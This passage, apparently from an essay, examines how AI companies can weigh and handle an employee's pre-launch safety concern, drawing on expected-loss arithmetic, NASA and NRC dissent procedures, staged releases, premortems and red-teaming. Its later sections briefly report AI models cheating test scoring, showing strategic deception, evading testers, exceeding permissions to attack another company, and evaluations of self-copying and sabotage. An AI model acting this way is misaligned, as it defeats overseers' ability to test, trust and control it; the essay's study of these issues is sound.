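One paper studies how a regulator should control a firm that may know more than the regulator does and cares too little about the harm or too much about the gains. It proposes a cap on how far the technology may spread by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower than the cap but not faster, because a firm this eager will hold back only when waiting might reveal bad news, and then its caution also helps everyone else. The paper proves that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, assuming that the technology can't be scaled back. A company could use the same idea by having its launch committee cap how many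 users a product may reach by each date, which is one argument for a staged release.

### Where do the numbers come from?

This arithmetic depends on two guesses, Ruth's 2 per cent and the size of the harm. There are no repeated launches of this assistant from which to estimate the probability, and base rates for such concerns barely exist. Hagiwara and colleagues note that the money value an analyst puts on health or life can strongly affect the result. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the 500 people in Ruth's example died, the harm would be at least $5 billion, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.16 per cent.

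The cost of a delay is also uncertain. A manager may say that two weeks cost $6 million because the product would earn that much in two weeks. But if two-thirds of those customers buy it two weeks later instead, the real cost is closer to $2 million, and the test is worth running if the chance of serious harm is above about 0.6 per cent.

Rough guesses can be enough to decide whether to test when the whole plausible range falls on one side of the break-even point. If Ruth and her manager think the chance of harm is between 3 and 15 per cent, they should test, whichever of them is closer to the truth. If their range is 0.5 to 5 per cent, it includes the break-even point, so they can't decide from the estimate alone. They could then look for a cheap check that would narrow the range.

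Companies should not leave a concern out of the calculation just because they have no number for it. Omitting it has the same effect as estimating the risk at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

A larger difficulty is that the people supplying the numbers care about the answer. Once they know the break-even point, they can choose a number that appears to justify what they already wanted to do. If Ruth's manager writes 1.5 per cent instead of 2, the recommendation changes from testing to launching, and nobody could show that he was wrong. Ruth could as easily write 5 per cent to support testing.

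It is harder to bias the estimates if the people making them write them down separately before anyone calculates the break-even point, and if at least one of those people has nothing to gain from the launch date. They should also record the reasons for each number. A colleague can check an estimate like "Two per cent, because one of the fifty long chats I read went badly." These habits won't remove bias, but dismissing a concern without any numbers is at least as open to bias and leaves nothing to check.

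### Tiny chances of enormous harm

When a possible harm is enormous, its expected loss can justify a long delay even if the harm is very unlikely. If an employee says that a product has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, about a year's output of the world economy, the expected loss is $100 million, which equals the cost of 33 weeks of delay. A colleague who imagined a harm ten times worse, with the same probability, could justify an even longer delay. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

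Before agreeing to a delay, a company can ask how, step by step, the product would cause the disaster. A scenario with no mechanism deserves a much lower probability than one in a million. The company can also ask whether delay carries remote dangers of its own and what it would learn by waiting. A two-week test that has no chance of detecting the danger is pointless, however bad the disaster would be. If the newest models can fool their testers, as some employees fear, the company has to choose between restricting the model and accepting the risk.

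But ignoring every small probability would be a mistake. Averages are a good guide for a company that makes hundreds of similar decisions and can make up for a bad one with the others, but a poor guide to a disaster that would destroy the company or kill thousands of people, because other decisions couldn't make up for that loss.

For catastrophic harms, a company may prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk and refuse to exceed it for more revenue. Hagiwara and colleagues model a regulator with such a limit, which acts if the risk is almost certainly above the limit, does nothing if it is almost certainly below, and otherwise asks for more data. This approach avoids assigning a dollar value to catastrophe, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the rule doesn't account for the cost of meeting it.

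### The precautionary principle

Some people think society shouldn't use calculations at all to decide about serious, poorly understood dangers. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its mildest form holds that a serious threat may justify action before anyone has proved that it is real. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the principle to AI, while citing critics who think it would hold back progress.

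This mild version fits well with expected loss. It rules out the first answer Ruth's manager gave, that she has no proof, and the term "cost-effective" leaves room for a calculation like the one above. However, it doesn't tell him how long to wait.

In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, in this case Ruth's company.

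The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this stronger version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries risks. Banning a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. A rule against any step that might do harm would therefore forbid both the medicine and the ban.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than technology, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is and what else a precaution will change. His list is useful for checking an alarmed employee's judgment. But in a company about to launch, the same habits can favor launching, because a missed launch date is the loss everyone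 can easily picture.

His criticism is convincing against a rule that forbids all risk, but weaker against one that treats permanent harm differently. A company that waits two weeks can still launch afterwards, but a company that launches can't undo lasting harm to people. By Arrow and Fisher's argument, this difference favours waiting if the company will learn something in those two weeks, even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse. Sunstein has since made a similar argument himself. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which people give up some benefit to keep their options open while they learn more, and he thinks this is often worthwhile.

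Defenders of precaution also deny that the risks on each side are usually comparable. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues in its post *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that drilling for oil at sea risks a catastrophe, while saving energy instead carries no appreciable risk. Companies sometimes have a safer option like that, such as launching Ruth's assistant with its memory switched off.

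Delay can also do permanent harm, so irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but will permanently lose a stable climate if they wait too long.

There is also little evidence on how large option value tends to be. The OECD found only a handful of studies, all about the environment. In one study of Costa Rica's forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to learn more before committing accounted for over three-quarters of what they would pay. If the forest result is the better guide, Ruth and her manager should spend most of their effort estimating how many people the assistant might hurt and how badly.

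## What steps should a company take when a concern is raised?

Estimates like Ruth's are useful only if somebody's job is to collect them and act on the result. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in January 2003, engineers asked several managers for an easy check on a possible danger and never got it.

### The pictures of Columbia's wing

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Film of the launch showed the strike but not the damage. As the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing's front edge and melted the structure behind it. Columbia broke apart 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts.

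The day after Columbia's launch, Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to request images from the military, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. This was the first of three requests for pictures by NASA engineers or managers, Spaceflight Now reports, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One was an e-mail that the engineer Rodney Rocha sent four days into the flight, asking whether the crew had instructions to inspect the left wing. Nobody answered it, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

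Hale eventually approached the Air Force. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out who needed the pictures. She found no one who would state a formal requirement, and she had the request cancelled without asking the engineers assessing the strike. Those engineers later heard that they would have to show a mandatory need for pictures, which was hard to do without seeing the damage. They had to estimate it with a computer model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. The board noted that NASA had asked its engineers to prove that a situation was unsafe, as it had with Challenger 17 years earlier.

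Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting another agency's offer to photograph the shuttle. Furniss reported that nobody yet knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The board's final report concluded that a second shuttle might have reached the crew before their supplies ran out, if NASA had recognised the damage within the first week and almost everything had gone right. Photographing the shuttle would have required little effort by comparison, so it was worth doing even if serious damage seemed unlikely.

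NASA had a safety office before the Columbia accident. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) reports that its staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. A company that responds to a bad launch by hiring a head of safety may therefore change very little.

### How NASA handles dissent now

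The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only they could waive those requirements. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify separately that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times before Challenger.

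NASA adopted a version of this, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and added a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They take it to the next manager up and notify the manager above that one. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. The manager's decision goes into the project's records, and a dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal upwards, as far as NASA's Administrator.

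The joint document is the best part of this procedure. Boisjoly's warning about cold grew weaker as other people summarised it for their superiors. A dissenter who has to approve the document can prevent that. Having to agree on the facts may also help her find out early that she was mistaken about some of them.

Dissenters at NASA can still be overruled. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. The two men recorded their objections on the flight's readiness certificate but did not appeal, because they accepted his reasoning about the crew's safety. Discovery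 flew safely in July. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, but he made the decision openly, knew what he was rejecting, and gave a reason that others could examine.

It is unclear how well the procedure works in general. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, compared several organisations' arrangements. NASA also offered an anonymous route and an ombudsman, but it measured performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys.

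### Two ways to dissent at the NRC

An employee of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who helps write or review a draft can formally refuse to agree to it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Employees can challenge a position the agency has already adopted by filing a differing professional opinion, according to NRC training slides. Under NRC rules, they are supposed to talk to their supervisor before using either procedure.

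An NRC (2023) directive describes the second procedure. The employee writes down the agency's position, her view, what might happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view, and some alternatives. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. A programme manager screens the submission and may bring the two sides together to settle it informally. If that fails, a panel of normally three people reviews it, including someone the employee suggested if she supplied a list of reviewers. The chair can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss, and panel members should not have helped form the disputed position.

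Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. Her motives and qualifications should play no part in the review. The panel then reports to a senior manager, who doesn't have to follow its advice but must send her a decision with reasons and any follow-up work. She can appeal once, usually to the agency's executive director, whose decision is final. In 2023 the NRC had these goals:

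| Stage | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at informal settlement | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total before any appeal | 135 |
| Appeal, from filing to decision | 77 |

A case that went to appeal would take about ten months even if everyone met the goals. That may be tolerable when the dispute is about a permanent regulation, but it is much less so when it is about a temporary permission. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one of its two generators out of action. The owner asked to extend that to 21 days and then to 62, and NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the agency's approval. On the 2023 schedule, they would have received a decision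 on those opinions about four months after the 62 days ended.

Another weakness is that the manager who makes the decision normally runs the office that produced the disputed document, even though the panel is independent. If an AI company copied this process, a neutral reviewer would advise the head of the product, who would then decide whether to delay her own launch.

#### What the staff complained about

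Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, surveys and written comments. Some were that the procedures were slow or took more effort than the issue warranted, and others were about the reviewers' independence, objectivity and qualifications. He warned that a bad experience could discourage people from dissenting again, either because they didn't trust the process to reach a sound decision or because they feared the consequences for themselves. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but couldn't confirm or refute the others.

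Slowness is also the problem the agency has since tackled most aggressively. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March the NRC cut its target for reviewing a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 days, should now take 11 to 15. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, and they no longer reconsider issues the agency has already addressed. Two trial reviews, both of non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 days. Employees use the procedures about ten times a year at most, so it will take a while to learn whether the faster reviews are less thorough or otherwise worse.

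The agency now also ranks each issue by safety significance at the start and spends more effort on the higher-ranked ones. This is sensible for an ordinary technical dispute, but it could fail badly for a speculative concern, because the two sides disagree about how significant the concern is. A screener who shares the manager's view of Ruth's worry would rank it low, and the review would then be too brief to show that the ranking was mistaken.

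Putting dissent in writing lets other people find it later, whether or not it succeeds. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that the staff had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved new screening criteria in March 2026. That September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur wrote to the agency to request every dissent filed against its current set of rule changes, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They could not have requested objections that employees had raised only in conversation.

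### Why not let anyone stop the launch?

Some industries let any worker halt the job. American offshore oil operators must give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes when the person in overall charge decides the danger has passed, and somebody records the decision. At Toyota, a worker can pull a cord to report a problem, but a team leader gets a chance to fix it before the line stops.

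Both methods work best for faults that people can see. A worker who notices a badly fitted door can point at it, the team leader can check it in seconds, and both will know when it is fixed. Ruth has no visible fault to show anyone, so if she stopped the launch, nobody could say what would have to happen before it could restart.

Stop-work authority is also little help to people who don't recognise the danger. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority in April 2010. They misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed, and nobody stopped the job. The rig exploded that evening, and 11 people died.

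AI companies could still use stop-work authority during testing. Staff can see the fault when an agent is on the internet without permission, and pausing one evaluation is far less disruptive than delaying a product. If OpenAI had expected its on-call staff to pause the test on 27 June and investigate afterwards, they might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### A sequence for Ruth's concern

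No existing procedure quite fits a concern like Ruth's, but a company could put one together from these parts. The timetable below assumes her launch is ten working days away.

| Step | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the concern | Day 1 | Inference from research on why employees stay silent |
| Restate it as a claim that a test could contradict | Day 2 | NRC and NASA practice; the emphasis on testing is inference |
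| Name a reviewer who does not own the launch date | Day 2 | Columbia investigation; NASA and NRC practice |
| Set a time limit | Day 2, for an answer by day 5 | NRC data on delays; the length is a guess |
| Choose a response | Day 5 | Expected-loss arithmetic, with rough inputs |
| Write a disposition | Day 6 | NASA and NRC practice |
| Allow one appeal | Days 7 and 8 | NRC practice; limiting it to one is a judgement |
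| Check again after release | Weekly, then at six months | Inference from Challenger and GPT-4o |

The evidence for these steps is modest. Accident investigators have shown that the lack of some of them contributed to disasters, and careful organisations have adopted most of them. But no study seems to have compared launches with and without such a procedure.

Acknowledging the concern takes a few minutes. Someone tells Ruth who will review it and when she will hear back. Rocha was told less than this. If the danger could be immediate, the same person also alerts whoever can pause the launch that day, as senior NRC officials are supposed to act at once on urgent submissions.

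Restating the concern so that it can be tested is harder. "The assistant might make vulnerable people worse" is too vague. Ruth and the reviewer might settle on the prediction that, when simulated users with a fixed delusion talk to the assistant every day for three months, it will endorse the delusion at least twice as often with memory as without. The comparison matters because the assistant probably endorses a few delusions even without memory. They should also agree before the test on what result would satisfy Ruth, or she may be tempted to find fault with the test if it doesn't support her concern. Some concerns can't be restated this way, and then the reviewer should say so in writing and judge them on the proposed mechanism rather than dismiss them for being vague.

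The reviewer needs to know enough about testing to follow the argument, and must be someone who won't lose a bonus or promotion if the launch slips. In a large company, that could be an engineer from another product. In a start-up of twelve people, everybody has a stake in the launch date, so an outside adviser may be the only option.

A time limit keeps the review from dragging on indefinitely or ending after the launch. The company should also decide what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. If the feature launches by default, a busy manager can defeat the concern by doing nothing. It is better to keep the disputed feature off until the reviewer answers. An employee could abuse that rule by objecting on the last afternoon before launch, so the reviewer should be able to reject an obviously weak concern within hours, with a reason.

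### Options between launching and stopping

By day 5, the reviewer has read fifty long conversations from the internal trial, one of which went badly, and has to make a recommendation. It shouldn't be framed as a choice between launching and not launching.

| Response | For Ruth's assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted test | Run the simulated three-month conversations | Real users may behave differently |
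| Narrower feature | Launch with memory off, or erase it after a week | Users lose whatever good the memory would do |
| Staged release | Turn memory on for a small group first | Misses slow or rare harm |
| Monitoring with a preset withdrawal threshold | Turn memory off if bad conversations pass an agreed rate | Acts only after some users have had them |

The company can combine these by launching on time with memory off and spending the next two weeks running Ruth's test on the finished product. If memory accounts for a third of the new version's value, the wait costs $1 million a week instead of $3 million. Using the same invented figures as before, the expected loss is $4.57 million, compared with $8.57 million for holding back the whole product and $10 million for launching everything now. The saving depends on the assistant being safe without its memory and on engineers being able to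 switch the memory off cleanly. Someone should check both before the company promises this kind of launch.

A company has to set its withdrawal threshold before the data arrive, or the threshold may creep upwards as Marshall's tolerance for O-ring damage did. Suppose Ruth's company expects two bad conversations in every 1,000 long ones and would consider five unacceptable. Every week it reviews 2,000 long conversations from users who have agreed to this, and it turns memory off if it finds eight or more bad ones. At the expected rate, it would do so needlessly in about 5 per cent of weeks. At the unacceptable rate, each weekly review would have about a 78 per cent chance of catching the problem. Someone other than the product's manager should decide whether to waive the threshold, for the same reason that the Columbia board wanted to take waivers away from the shuttle programme.

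### What a staged release cannot reveal

A staged release is a natural compromise for many faults. Real users do things that no tester thought of, and a model that behaves well only under apparent test conditions may reveal the problem in ordinary use. But a small release that goes well can reassure people about harms that had almost no chance of showing up in it.

A small trial will usually miss a rare harm, and ruling one out takes a large trial. If nobody in a group of n people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out serious harm to more than one user in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 users with no harm among them. If it would hear about only one case in ten, it would need about three million users and no reports of harm.

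Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect in a staged release, because adding users doesn't make them appear sooner. Ruth's company would have to keep the first group small for three months, which few product managers would consider a launch.

Some harms are also hard to distinguish from ordinary misfortune. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Among 10,000 users followed for three months, the expected number of new cases would be below one if the assistant had no effect and between one and two if it doubled the risk, a difference too small to detect. Among a million users over the same period, the same doubling would mean about 130 cases instead of 67, which would be obvious to anyone who was counting cases and had a comparable group without the assistant.

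Other harms fall on people outside the first group of users, such as someone whose face appears in a forged picture. Some depend on how many people use the product. An assistant that gives everyone the same investment tip is harmless with 1,000 users but could move a market with 50 million. Criminals who would misuse the product may also not be in the first group.

### Trial and error at OpenAI

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems one after another, watches what goes wrong and strengthens its safeguards. David Robinson, who led the company's launch safety reports before resigning, criticized this policy in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures are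 growing as systems become more capable. He also wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies build stronger systems.

Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so he knew the system he was criticising. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

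OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That answers the charge of recklessness but not his argument about trial and error. In 2023 the company defended iterative deployment more fully, arguing that laboratory research can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, and that releasing gradually better systems gives society time to adapt. It had some evidence for the first point. In 2022 it reported that it had worried about people using GPT-3 for political disinformation, but that the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products.

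Both sides can cite the GPT-4o update. Users quickly found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, as the company's theory would predict, but those users had not agreed to test anything. Robinson's comparison with aviation leaves out that flying became safe partly because people investigated decades of crashes. He can still fairly use it to argue that airlines don't find out whether a new wing holds by flying paying passengers on it.

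Learning by release makes sense when each mistake does limited damage and the company notices it quickly. An irritating model personality meets both conditions, but an agent that can break into other companies' servers does not, and neither does the harm Ruth fears. So OpenAI can be right about most of its updates even if Robinson is right about the most important ones. A company that relies on iterative deployment should say, for each concern, how it would notice the harm and how many people would be harmed before it noticed.

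### The decision, the appeal and the second look

On day 6, Ruth gets a written decision of about half a page. The launch will go ahead with memory off. The reviewer recommended this and the launch committee agreed, because one of the fifty long conversations went badly and no existing test covers more than one conversation. The company will turn memory on if the simulated test finds no problems, and will reopen the question if the weekly review exceeds its threshold or anyone reports a harmed user. If the committee had rejected the reviewer's advice, it would have had to explain why. Harrison found a similar rule at the US Food and Drug Administration, where decision-makers who go against a recommendation must explain their reasons in a memo.

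Ruth's manager may object to the result, just as Ruth would have objected to a refusal, so either of them should be able to appeal. The appeal goes to one executive who ranks above both the reviewer and the product's manager and who answers within two days. It should address mistakes in the decision, as NRC appeals are supposed to, because new evidence can reopen the case without an appeal. NASA allows several levels of appeal, but a company with two working days left before a launch has time for only one. After the appeal, Ruth does her assigned work even if she lost, as the NRC expects of its dissenters.

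Companies are most likely to skip the check after six months, because by then everyone is working on another launch. In this check, someone compares what Ruth predicted with what happened, including in the simulated test, and adds the result to the disposition of her concern. The NRC keeps its dissent files for 30 years. If an AI company kept its own for even two or three years, it would begin to learn how often its worried employees are right.

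## Do red teams and appointed critics find what worried employees see?

Ruth found her problem by accident while trying out the assistant. A company that doesn't want to rely on such luck can assign people to look for trouble before a launch. It can have a red team attack the product, tell someone to argue against the launch (a devil's advocate), or ask the team to imagine that the product has failed and explain why (a premortem). Each can bring out objections that nobody would otherwise have raised. But an assigned critic seems to stimulate less thought than a sincere one, and a red team mostly finds the kinds of harm it was told to look for.

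### How the methods work

A red team for Ruth's assistant might be twenty people with early access, a list of harms and a deadline. They might try to get instructions for making a poison, or trick the assistant into revealing what another user had told it. When an attack works, they write down the exact steps so that engineers can repeat it and fix the fault.

A launch committee can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against release whatever she really thinks. She doesn't need access to the product to point out, for example, that the user trial measured whether people liked the assistant, not whether it was good for them. Her colleagues know she is only doing a job, so they are less likely to hold her objections against her.

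*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, especially ones they would normally think impolitic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session, someone who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said that software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

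Klein recommends holding a premortem at the start of a project. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* warns that teams facing a deadline are more likely to avoid hard truths. With two weeks left before launch, Ruth's company could still hold a premortem, but her colleagues would have a strong reason not to raise any problem that would take three weeks to check.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

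In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis that statistically combined earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. The comparison was mostly with people who received an expert's recommendation without any criticism of it. Schwenk's result is therefore a good reason to appoint a critic if a launch meeting would otherwise have none.

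Ruth's company already has a critic, though. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic does as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly came up with further support for the view they already held.

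*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate's effect depends on what participants know about the advocate's real opinion. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants produced, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three.

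Even a devil's advocate who believed the case did worse, which is a little surprising. Apparently the assignment itself weakens the effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a sincere challenge frees others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong, which is a reason to let Ruth speak at the launch meeting.

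These experiments hold the arguments constant, which is good design but probably understates Ruth's advantage. She has spent weeks with the assistant and can describe particular conversations, while a devil's advocate with one evening to prepare would have to guess. On the other hand, the experiments didn't measure how dissent hurts the dissenter. Burris found that managers tend to rate employees who challenge them lower, and a devil's advocate may avoid that. A company could use both by having Ruth present her own concern and appointing a devil's advocate when nobody has come forward.

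### Does imagining failure help by 30 per cent?

People who recommend premortems often cite a gain of 30 per cent. It comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but its meaning has changed along the way:

| Source | What rises, or what the 30 per cent refers to |
|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | The number of reasons people give for an outcome |
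| Klein (2007) | The ability to identify reasons for future outcomes correctly |
| Alliance for Decision Education | The chance of identifying future outcomes correctly |

In *The premortem*, Collins checked Klein's sentence against the original study. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. If Ruth's colleagues would normally think of ten ways for the launch to fail, the finding suggests they would think of thirteen in a premortem. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra three could include Ruth's concern or could all be implausible.

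Later experiments measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. In *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), 53 students reviewed a plan for responding to a security breach, and those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in a group made no significant difference, so members of a busy team could perhaps write their lists separately.

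Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither plan had a known outcome to compare with the ratings. In the 2010 study, confidence rebounded most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions. That is reasonable if the solutions work, but a team could feel reassured by fixes it has only written down.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to testing whether people find real dangers. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems, and gave it 45 minutes to review a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a historical project, so the researchers knew which unexpected risks the original team had missed. Experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. They found that the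 premortem teams identified more of those risks, and more risks that were both creative and plausible. This is probably the best evidence that a premortem could find a concern like Ruth's, although a torpedo fuse is easier to reason about than a lonely user's state of mind.

In one study, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on short field exercises, using either a premortem or the standard military planning method. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls and got stuck on one approach less often, without taking longer. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and judged them far better at bringing out risks. However, EFCOG was promoting the technique as a best practice.

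#### Finding a problem and then keeping the plan

It is less clear that teams act on the problems they find. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project. On average, a team thought of 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Teams commonly worried that their game was too complicated, yet surprisingly few simplified it. Companies similarly hear employees' warnings without changing much in response.

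In a premortem, people may also imagine failures they could not have prevented. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results. The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a product team might behave differently. Still, Ruth's colleagues could easily write "a competitor launched first" or "the press was unfair" without anyone writing "we never tested a conversation longer than a day". The leader could reduce this problem by asking for at least one cause that the team could have prevented.

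### What AI companies ask red teams to find

A red team has the advantage of testing the real product. In GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers and experts had spent over 9,000 hours on red-teaming. It directed them mainly towards planning violent attacks, getting around the model's safeguards, biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. These are sensible priorities for a company that fears malicious users, but Ruth's scenario involves no attacker. Its harm also takes months to build up, and the average tester spent only about 22 hours on GPT-5.

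Outside evaluators often have an even narrower task. METR examined whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving beyond human control, or by sabotaging its developers' work. METR's task did not include sycophancy, which OpenAI checked separately with automated tests.

Some red teams elsewhere do test for psychological harm. In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published lessons from testing more than 100 products, including a case study of how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, one of five in the paper. The team argued that standard tests measure known harms, while red teams can explore unfamiliar ones, which is true if their instructions allow it. In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues surveyed AI red-teaming in industry and research. They found that its purpose was often vague and that practices varied widely, including how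 the results affected decisions. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure-all came close to "security theater".

#### Time and the power to stop a launch

Red teams often have only a few weeks to work. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 about four weeks before release, and two outside groups had two weeks to try prompt injection on ChatGPT's connections to other services. After testing an earlier model, o3, in April 2025, METR said it had worked in a relatively short time and might have found greater abilities with more effort. Good testers can still notice things they weren't asked to look for. METR's main task was to measure what o3 could do, but in those few weeks it also noticed that the model sometimes tried to cheat the tests' scoring.

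Red teams and appointed critics normally report to the company that hired or invited them, and the company decides what to do. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice, said it had since fixed the fault behind much of the behaviour, and released a later version in May 2025. Apollo could not have blocked the launch, because Anthropic's policy at the time left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on its launches.

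The lack of a veto is defensible, since outside testers don't see everything the company knows and lose nothing if the launch is delayed. Whether they can tell anyone else what they found matters more. METR wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its GPT-5 report before publication. Readers should at least be told when a company has this power over a critic's report, as METR told them.

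### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

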